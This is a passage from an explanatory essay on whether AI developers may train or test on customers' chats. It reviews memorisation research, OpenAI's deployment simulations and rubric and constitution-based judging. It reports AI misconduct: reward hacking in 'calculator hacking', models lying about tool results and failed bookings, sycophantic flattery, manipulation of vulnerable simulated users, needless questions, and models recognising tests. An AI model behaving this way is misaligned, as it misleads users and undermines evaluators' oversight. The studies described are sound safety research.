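| Qwen-2.5 7B | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Email address | 5.5% | 13.2% |
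| Gemini-2.5-Flash | City | 2.9% | 8.1% |

The "before" column shows how often guessing succeeds, which is fairly often for email addresses because many contain the owner's name. Attacks worked better when the attacker knew more. When the attacker had the person's name and the general format of the training conversations, the success rate for cities in the Qwen model rose from 7.6% before fine-tuning to 22.3% after it. Larger models also leaked more. When the attacker had five guesses and a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning added nothing to the success rate for email addresses at 3 billion parameters, about 5 percentage points at 7 billion and about 14 at 14 billion.

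These are real leaks, but an attacker learns little about anyone from a list of 50 guesses that contains the right answer one time in six. The attacker also needs to see the model's probabilities, which many chat products don't show. Furukawa and Oprea also deliberately put the personal details in the assistant's replies, which are the part of a conversation that this kind of training teaches a model to reproduce.

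RLHF may also make a model memorise customers' words, even though it rewards the model's replies and uses those words only as a prompt. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) give some reason to think so in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They took a model that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning on public maths problems, gave it only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue 100,000 times. It reproduced some of the training questions word for word. Training had raised the probability of the model generating some questions about a millionfold, from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

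In a separate test on a model that had learned from example conversations, Barbero and colleagues found that searching for near-exact matches missed at least 90% of the recoverable data, because the model often changed small details such as the options in a multiple-choice question. Their attack doesn't work directly on closed products, where the user can't control the hidden markers around each message. They also found that models were more likely to memorise examples resembling something in their earlier training, so a standard fractions exercise is probably at more risk than one pupil's account of her weekend.

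Memorisation is a reason to keep sensitive text out of a model's weights, but not to stop an engineer reading a transcript to fix a bug or the developer scoring a new version on it. Whether it justifies a ban on training with de-identified text depends on how well the de-identification works. When Furukawa and Oprea ran the widely used tool Microsoft Presidio on their conversations, it missed nearly half the mentions of locations and mistook some medication quantities for dates of birth. The model they trained on the cleaned medical conversations also tended to write placeholders such as "PERSON" in its replies. Only 64% of its replies to requests involving personal details were free of placeholders, compared with 100% when the conversations were not cleaned.

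Better tools would make fewer of these mistakes, but a story can identify someone without any names. Sparks imagines a pupil writing an essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, and a teacher separately asking for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip there. Together, the two could identify one child. Sparks notes that no research has tested this on student data, though studies of other anonymised data have shown that current models can often re-identify people. Even aggregated summaries can leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) extracted people's illnesses from summaries of chats. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a result, offers a firmer guarantee but usually reduces quality.

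### Why deletion comes too late

A developer that finds private text in a trained model can't simply delete it. Training changes the weights in many small steps, which in the simplest case look like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t; x_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights before step $t$, $x_t$ is the example used at that step, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the example. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction, scaled by the small number $\eta$.

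Suppose the developer used the fractions conversation at step 1,000. Every later step started from weights the conversation had already changed, so subtracting that step's update wouldn't undo its effects on the later ones. To be sure of removing them, the developer has to go back to a copy of the model saved before step 1,000 and repeat all the later training without the conversation. That may take a manageable amount of compute if the conversation came late in post-training, but it takes an enormous amount if it came early in pretraining. Training the model to withhold the text takes less compute but is less reliable, because later fine-tuning can bring memorised text back, as *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains.

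In *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, the FTC avoided this problem by requiring the company to delete the models themselves. The order covered any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with personal information that Edmodo had collected from children without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation. Edmodo had 60 days to destroy the information and 90 days to destroy the models, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Education Technology Provider Edmodo*. The FTC set a $6 million penalty but suspended it because the company couldn't pay.

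Supporters of a ban can fairly conclude that keeping conversations out of training is much easier than removing their influence afterwards. If a developer had mixed one school's conversations into a general model, an order like the one against Edmodo would destroy the model for every other customer too, and a regulator might hesitate to ask for that. But the Edmodo order didn't apply to models built with proper authorisation. As a precedent, it supports strict enforcement of consent rules more than it supports a ban that applies even with consent.

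### Trust

Supporters also expect narrow exceptions to widen, largely because "improve" can mean either repairing a broken button or training the next model. The developer decides which it means, usually in private. Even the school standard lets companies use telemetry for "product improvements".

A complete ban is also easier to explain than one with exceptions. In *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026), Michael Mulgrew, who leads New York City's teachers' union, describes a parent with two jobs asking what happens to their child's data, and wonders what follows if the teacher can't give an assurance. Under a complete ban, the teacher can say "Nothing your child types will train an AI," which a parent can understand. If there are exceptions, the teacher has to explain telemetry and safety classifiers, and then trust the company to apply the exceptions honestly.

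Some large companies have reached a similar view about their own secrets, as Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) describes. Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable promise not to store prompts and responses after serving them (zero data retention). Nvidia restricted Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks, and Booz Allen Hamilton barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. The companies were reacting partly to Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to give itself the right to keep usage logs for its Fable model for 30 days to guard against "complex and novel attacks". OpenAI also faced claims that it might have trained on user data to help solve a maths problem.

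OpenAI and Anthropic respond that they don't train on business customers' data by default, though they do collect metadata. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, OpenAI says it uses this metadata only to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its usage data and doesn't train on metadata. Reuters gives no evidence for the claim about the maths problem. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to encourage such fears, because it sells isolated cloud systems as an alternative.

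A model can leak a company's secrets without reproducing any sentence it was trained on. Barbero and colleagues had a model generate about 930,000 examples resembling its training data, then trained a second model on them. On most of eight benchmarks, the second model came close to one trained on the original data, although it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with 66%. A competitor could therefore gain much of the benefit of a training set it had never seen. However, the experiment recovered the value of a whole training set, so it doesn't show that the same could be done for one customer's chip designs, which would be a tiny part of a general model's data. Removing names would do little to protect a company, because its secrets are in the content.

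The argument from trust supports the widest ban, covering benchmarks, telemetry and perhaps storage, because outsiders can't easily see what a developer does with the data it holds. That argument would be weaker if independent auditors could check. There is also little evidence that exceptions widen. Anthropic's June change concerned storage for security, and the rules on training with pupils' data became stricter in 2026. The unions accepted an exception for safety tools, which suggests that they think some learning is worth the risk.

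### Can developers pay for the evidence instead?

Critics of a complete ban object that it leaves the people it protects with a less tested assistant. A developer that can learn only from adults who chat at home will tend to fix the problems those adults have. The tutor might keep accepting 2/5 from pupils who bring in their notes, and the pupils who differ most from those adults, such as those still learning English, might do worst.

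Supporters reply that the developer can pay for what it needs. It can recruit pupils with their parents' permission, hire teachers to write and judge conversations, or license existing data. For example, the school standard requires a company to fund a peer-reviewed equity study within 12 months. The academy or an independent academic institution chooses the researchers, and the company can't edit or delay what they publish.

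This reply is convincing for the fractions failure. Once somebody suspects that the tutor gives in to appeals to a pupil's notes, a few paid teachers can test it in an afternoon. Rare failures cost more to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a developer needs about 3,000 of them. If each costs $10 to stage, the total is $30,000, which a large company can easily afford. The same chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations costs about $3 million. The staged conversations must also resemble real ones closely enough for the failure to appear, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what the failure is.

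## The case that real conversations are needed to find failures

Opponents of a complete ban argue that nobody would think to stage many of the failures that occur, and that developers find them by looking at what users type. OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence for this view, some from testing new models on old conversations and some from studying conversations that went badly.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

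In a deployment simulation, a developer replays the openings of past conversations with a new model to predict how it will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The method is intended as an alternative to ordinary test sets, which miss uses that nobody anticipated and contain far more difficult prompts than real traffic does. Models can also often detect that they are being tested.

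The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model, which is not yet public, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer wasn't already tracking.
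4. The developer adds any important discoveries to its list, fixes the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and counts how often each kind of misbehaviour appears. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecast.

Suppose the sample includes the fractions conversation at the point where the pupil cites her notes as proof that she's right. The developer deletes the reply in which the tutor gave in, has the new version write its own, and checks whether it gives in too. Nobody had to think of the notes in advance. But the simulation covers only one reply, so it wouldn't show whether a tutor that holds firm at this point would give in after her third protest. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates.

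OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed account identifiers and other identifying details. The conversations covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. At the $10 per staged conversation assumed earlier, replacing just the GPT-5.4 conversations would cost about $7 million.

GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about what a tool had returned, but not for sycophancy. The closest match for the flattering tutor is probably "fabricated facts", which means presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't. The tutor would count only if its reasoning still gave the answer as 5/6.

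### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they found that the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The gap narrowed when they included smaller changes, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

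Nine of the 13 large changes come from retrospective tests on models that OpenAI had already released. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because the prompts elicited no extremist content from any of the models and the predicted change was therefore zero.

A bigger limitation is that Challenging Prompts also consists of real conversations, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The result therefore shows that a representative sample of real conversations predicts changes better than a deliberately difficult one, but the study didn't compare real conversations with ones staged by paid teachers.

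The forecasts of exact rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way. On the published GPT-5.4 figures alone, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, compared with about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

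That simple forecast of no change proved hard to beat. Williams and colleagues had decided in advance to score each forecast with this formula:

$$\ell(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies sampled after release, $K$ is the number of those that showed the misbehaviour, and $p$ is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. The formula heavily penalises a forecast that the misbehaviour will almost never happen if it turns out to be fairly common.

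For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better ($p = 0.66$ in a one-sided test). The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
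| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | No change |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This pattern is useful because developers most need to know about large changes. But before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust.

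The average also depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast on average if fabricated facts were excluded. It correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, and would have lost by more if that category were excluded. Twenty rates from one release are too few to show which forecast is better in general.

The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also weakens them as evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The published figures use the April forecasts, so the figures don't quite show that OpenAI could have predicted these rates before release.

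The first forecasts did better than Challenging Prompts on average, but the difference could easily have been chance ($p = 0.13$). The April forecasts did much better ($p = 0.006$). After seeing the results, the researchers corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, which raised the April $p$-value to 0.047. They published all three versions and say nobody should treat the corrected result as confirmation.

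### Calculator hacking

The best evidence that real conversations reveal unexpected failures comes from GPT-5.1, which had a habit of using its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT over the four releases. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and concluded that the audit would have exposed the behavior before release. The old conversations didn't need to contain calculator hacking, because ordinary requests were enough to trigger it in the new model.

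This is only one success, and it involved a fairly common behaviour in a model whose problem OpenAI already knew about. Someone writing arithmetic test questions might also have found it, but nobody would have had a particular reason to check whether the model was pretending to search.

The simulation then badly underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It predicted that calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, which would have led a developer relying on the forecast to think it had nearly solved the problem, but the rate more than tripled.

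To find out why, the researchers split the error into two parts. Write $r(5.4)$ for GPT-5.4's real rate, and $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for its rate when it replays openings from conversations with GPT-5.2. Then:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of people having different conversations with the two models. The second compares GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in the real product, on conversations from the same period, so it measures how realistic the simulation is. The factors can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

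Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the second factor. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspected the main cause was that the simulated model ran through different software from the real product, and says it has since fixed this. That is fairly encouraging, because a difference in software is easier to correct than a change in what people ask.

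OpenAI now uses the method when it launches models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, produced no calculator hacking and no new kinds of misalignment. The simulation also forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, which OpenAI judged acceptable.

To check how realistic the simulation had become, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much. Calculator hacking did not appear in the GPT-5.6 simulation, but this is only moderately reassuring because an earlier version of the simulation had badly underestimated it.

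OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown behaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds of misalignment that occur at a rate above about 1 in 35,000, and this assumes their audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

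### Whether models can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To see how often a model might recognise one, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read its own conversations in a fresh session and say which were tests. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For ordinary test sets, which included coding tasks, competition mathematics and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, the figure was at least 98.9%.

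Real conversations may have less of an advantage over invented ones when the assistant is a tutor. GPT-5.2 often seemed to recognise tests by obvious features such as exam-style questions, and many of the real conversations it mistook for tests were requests for help with school assignments. A real pupil's fractions problem can look like a test, so an invented problem may not stand out much.

Newer models seem more likely to notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes replaying 54,218 tasks from employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

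Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat, because the simulation has to invent responses from the tools the agent tries to use. So this result doesn't overturn the one from ChatGPT, but developers can't assume that real openings will keep better models from recognising a simulation. OpenAI also checked whether awareness of the simulation explained Astra's good behaviour. When it left out tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

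### Whose conversations OpenAI used

All the ChatGPT results come from people who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. They also excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations and anything with a file attached. They therefore didn't validate the method on the kind of customer that a no-training rule usually protects.

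Those customers' conversations could easily differ from consumers'. A pupil may upload a photo of her worksheet, a nurse may attach a patient's chart, and a tutoring company adds its own instructions and tools to the model. Differences between the simulated and the real product caused the study's worst errors. Forecasts based on older public conversations were also less accurate than those based on recent ChatGPT conversations, which suggests that the choice of conversations matters.

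If developers need representative conversations to find failures, consumers' conversations may not be enough to find the failures that affect schools and hospitals. OpenAI's study excluded those customers, so it can't show how many such failures developers would miss by relying on consumers' conversations.

### Failures that appear in the user's reaction

A deployment simulation uses only what people typed before the model's reply. Their later messages can reveal failures that nobody could spot from the reply alone. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models as "AI judges" to find these failures.

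The judges search past ChatGPT conversations, again from users who allow this, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. They then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence. They group similar cases to show which problems recur, without needing to be told what kind of failure to look for.

In one case, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and confidently described a weaker earthquake somewhere else. When the user questioned this several times, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area.

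In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, without making clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user then reported that all their data was gone. Someone who read only the request and the code might have thought the answer was fine, so the user's next message was the best evidence of the failure.

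Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. She doesn't give the underlying rates. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, for example, about 98% of those the judges picked out for worsening mood would contain none. The signal makes the search more efficient, but the judges would still have to find the few violations among the conversations it selects.

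Some evidence suggests that the judges do this work well. From conversations alone, they identified differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users and release notes had already described. More capable judges also agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a problem was. But these checks used known problems, so they don't show how many unknown failures the judges miss.

The method would probably miss the flattering tutor, because the pupil's mood improves when the tutor tells her that 2/5 is correct. It would probably also miss other failures that users enjoy, including much of the flattery in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI uses mood only to decide which conversations to examine and doesn't train its models to improve users' mood.

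### Training on users' next messages

Developers can also train a model directly on users' reactions, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did. They call their method self-distillation, because the same model acts as teacher and student.

The modest gains reported earlier came from a favourable sample. Other researchers had filtered the public WildChat collection for signs of feedback, such as complaints and corrections, and kept only about 3% of the conversations. The table compares training on 14,000 of the filtered conversations with training on 14,000 chosen at random from the whole collection.

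| Test of the 8-billion-parameter model | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (hard maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |

Random conversations still helped on two of the tests, but by about half as much, and they slightly worsened maths and coding. A smaller model trained on the filtered conversations improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval, but also got worse at maths and coding. The method copes fairly well with irrelevant messages. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", the method's calculation gave values close to zero, so training would hardly have changed the model.

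The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with simulated users who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. Another model played the users and judged the answers, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with real people.

A theoretical result in the same paper helps explain what the method teaches. Under idealised assumptions:

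$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

The left-hand side is the training signal for a whole reply $y$, given the conversation $x$ and the user's next message $o$. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is how much that user values the reply, and $Z$ is a normalising term. The method therefore trains the model towards what the person in the conversation wants. This works well when someone wants a more formal email, but much less well when a pupil wants to hear that her notes are right. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' messages may reward misleading replies, and that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless signals from manipulative ones.

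Developers can reduce this problem by adding evidence from outside the conversation. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a shopping assistant on real logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com. They first used reinforcement learning to make it give a higher rank to the product each customer eventually bought. They then had a language model discard customers' next messages that only changed the subject, and used a similar kind of self-distillation on the rest. They report better recommendations and more helpful replies than strong alternatives. The developer of an AI tutor might similarly use whether a student answers the next question correctly.

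These studies trained models on stored conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which describes an earlier method of this kind, reports clear improvements over strong alternatives and predicts major further gains from continually updating a deployed model. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so they didn't test that prediction.

### Testing on conversations and training on them

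The evidence for testing on real conversations is stronger than the evidence for training on them. Without changing any model's weights, OpenAI's simulation exposed a failure that nobody was tracking and usually got the direction of large changes right. The judges can also look for worsening moods without anyone training a model on what they find.

Once developers understand a failure, they can often correct it with invented examples, like the one the engineer wrote after reading the fractions transcript. To train a model out of calculator hacking, they could ask it invented arithmetic questions and reward it for describing its tools honestly.

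The training studies show that users' reactions are useful for training, but they don't show that developers lack a substitute. Kleine Buening and colleagues mainly compared their models with the same models before training, and didn't compare them with models trained on an equal number of conversations with paid participants. Their conversations also came from a public collection of people's chats with older OpenAI models, so the gains didn't depend on access to the trained model's own users.

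Opponents of a complete ban therefore have a better case for a testing exception than for a training exception. A testing exception would make little difference under default business terms, which often already allow quality checks. It would matter much more in schools, where replaying the fractions conversation with a new version of the tutor could violate both the school standard and California's new law.

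## The case that user ratings mislead and can be replaced

Training on users' reactions can also make an assistant worse. Critics argue that schools and hospitals lose little by forbidding it, because ratings are a poor guide to good behaviour and developers can find better guidance elsewhere. Their best evidence is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days.

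### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had individually looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). It also added to the reinforcement learning a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had some reason to expect the reward to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

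Offline tests of the new version generally looked good, and people in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company launched the update on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

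The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

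OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results from training the same model without the ratings, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed.

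The ratings misled OpenAI at two stages. They rewarded flattery in training, and then the A/B test, which also counted thumbs-up, made the resulting model look like an improvement. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committing to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

But real use exposed the fault within a weekend, after every earlier check had failed to stop it. OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. These are good reasons to watch what happens after release, but not to train on thumbs-up ratings.

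### How much weight is too much

A developer can add ratings to a sound reward and see no harm until the weight passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tutor can answer the pupil's protest about her notes honestly or with flattery. The honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward, and 60% of pupils like it. The flattering reply scores only 0.4, but 90% like it. If the developer adds the share of likes to the main reward with weight $w$, the totals are:

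$$R_{\text{honest}} = 1.0 + 0.6w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.4 + 0.9w$$

Flattery wins when $0.3w$ is greater than $0.6$, so when $w$ exceeds 2. Most pupils like the honest reply, and it loses anyway.

Under the formula for the ideal trained assistant, behaviour changes sharply around that point. The table assumes that the starting model gives the two replies equally often and that the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.1.

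| Weight on ratings, $w$ | Flattery's lead in total reward | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −0.3 | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | +0.3 | 95% |

The developer can also cross the threshold without changing $w$. With $w = 1$, the two replies tie if other changes halve the influence of the main reward, and the flattering reply scores higher if they weaken it further. This is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened to GPT-4o. In an A/B test that counted likes, the flattering tutor would win in every row of the table, by 90% to 60%.

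Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in general. Let $p$ be the chance that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief, and $p'$ the chance after ideal training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the replies that agree, where $r$ is the reward, and $m_0$ the same average over the replies that correct the user. Then:

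$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because these are averages of exponentials, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make $m_1$ larger even if most agreeing replies score badly. The size of the increase also depends on how often the model agreed before training. In the bottom row of the table, $m_1$ is about 20 times $m_0$, which raises a tutor's agreement rate from 50% to 95%, but from 1% to only 17%.

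Shapira and colleagues then checked how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

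So people's preferences favoured the truth more often than not, and a developer that discarded them entirely would lose useful information. Like John Schulman, Shapira and colleagues worry about people rating replies to their own prompts. They suspect that the bias is worst in these ratings, but haven't tested this. If they are right, a teacher's judgement of the fractions conversation is more reliable than the pupil's, even though the teacher wasn't in it.

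### Earlier experiments on training for approval

Researchers had warned about ratings before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

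In another setting, simulated users discussed harmful habits with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement of those habits, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, presumably because the tests included no users like the 2%.

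Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues designed some of their simulated users to be easy to exploit, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from ratings, but not how often it learns this from real ones. Five months later, the GPT-4o update produced a milder case with real users. OpenAI then used an automatic sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5.

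No real users rated replies in the 2024 experiment, but the model still learned to manipulate people. Replacing pupils with simulated pupils therefore doesn't help a developer if the simulated pupils' ratings determine the reward. The developer has to replace both the judgement of which reply is better and the conversations in which the replies occur.

### Judging replies by written principles

For the judgement, a developer can use another model and tell it in writing what to look for. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes its steps:

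1. The developer starts with a model that people's feedback has already made helpful, and gives it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The model criticises its own reply against the written principles, then rewrites it.
3. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten replies.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each prompt. A feedback model reads both, together with one principle picked at random, and gives the probability that each is the better one.
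5. These probabilities take the place of people's choices in training the reward model, and reinforcement learning goes ahead as usual.

A principle for the tutor might be "Prefer the reply that does not confirm a wrong answer, whatever source the pupil cites." If the feedback model gives the correction a 90% probability, training pulls the correction's score towards a lead of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2 points. The pupil's pleasure doesn't affect the score unless somebody writes a principle about it.

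The original method replaced people's judgements only about harm, but newer recipes use models for much more. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents describing a set of rules in many settings, and the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b on them. A second Claude model wrote questions to which the rules applied, and gpt-oss-20b answered them while shown the rules. The researchers kept the answers that followed the rules and trained the model to give them without seeing the rules. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a third Claude model scoring each answer against the rules. The rest of the training material came from existing collections of maths, coding and chat prompts.

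*Living constitutions* (2026) points out that anyone can read a written principle and argue with it. This makes written principles a better basis for a conversation with parents than a few million thumbs-up ratings. The same paper notes that AI feedback can only be as good as the model giving it. That limit isn't a problem when the model is checking a sum like 1/2 + 1/3, but it could matter more when the model has to judge whether a hint will help a confused nine-year-old or confuse her further.

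This approach may avoid training on the school's pupils' conversations while still relying on other people's. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, so a general model used as the judge has probably learned something from people who never thought about opting out. One customer's no-training clause doesn't protect those people.

### Judging replies by expert rubrics

A principle has to cover every conversation, so it is often vague about any particular one. A rubric is a marking scheme for a single conversation. An expert lists what a good reply should contain and what it must avoid, and assigns points to each item. A model then checks replies against the list.

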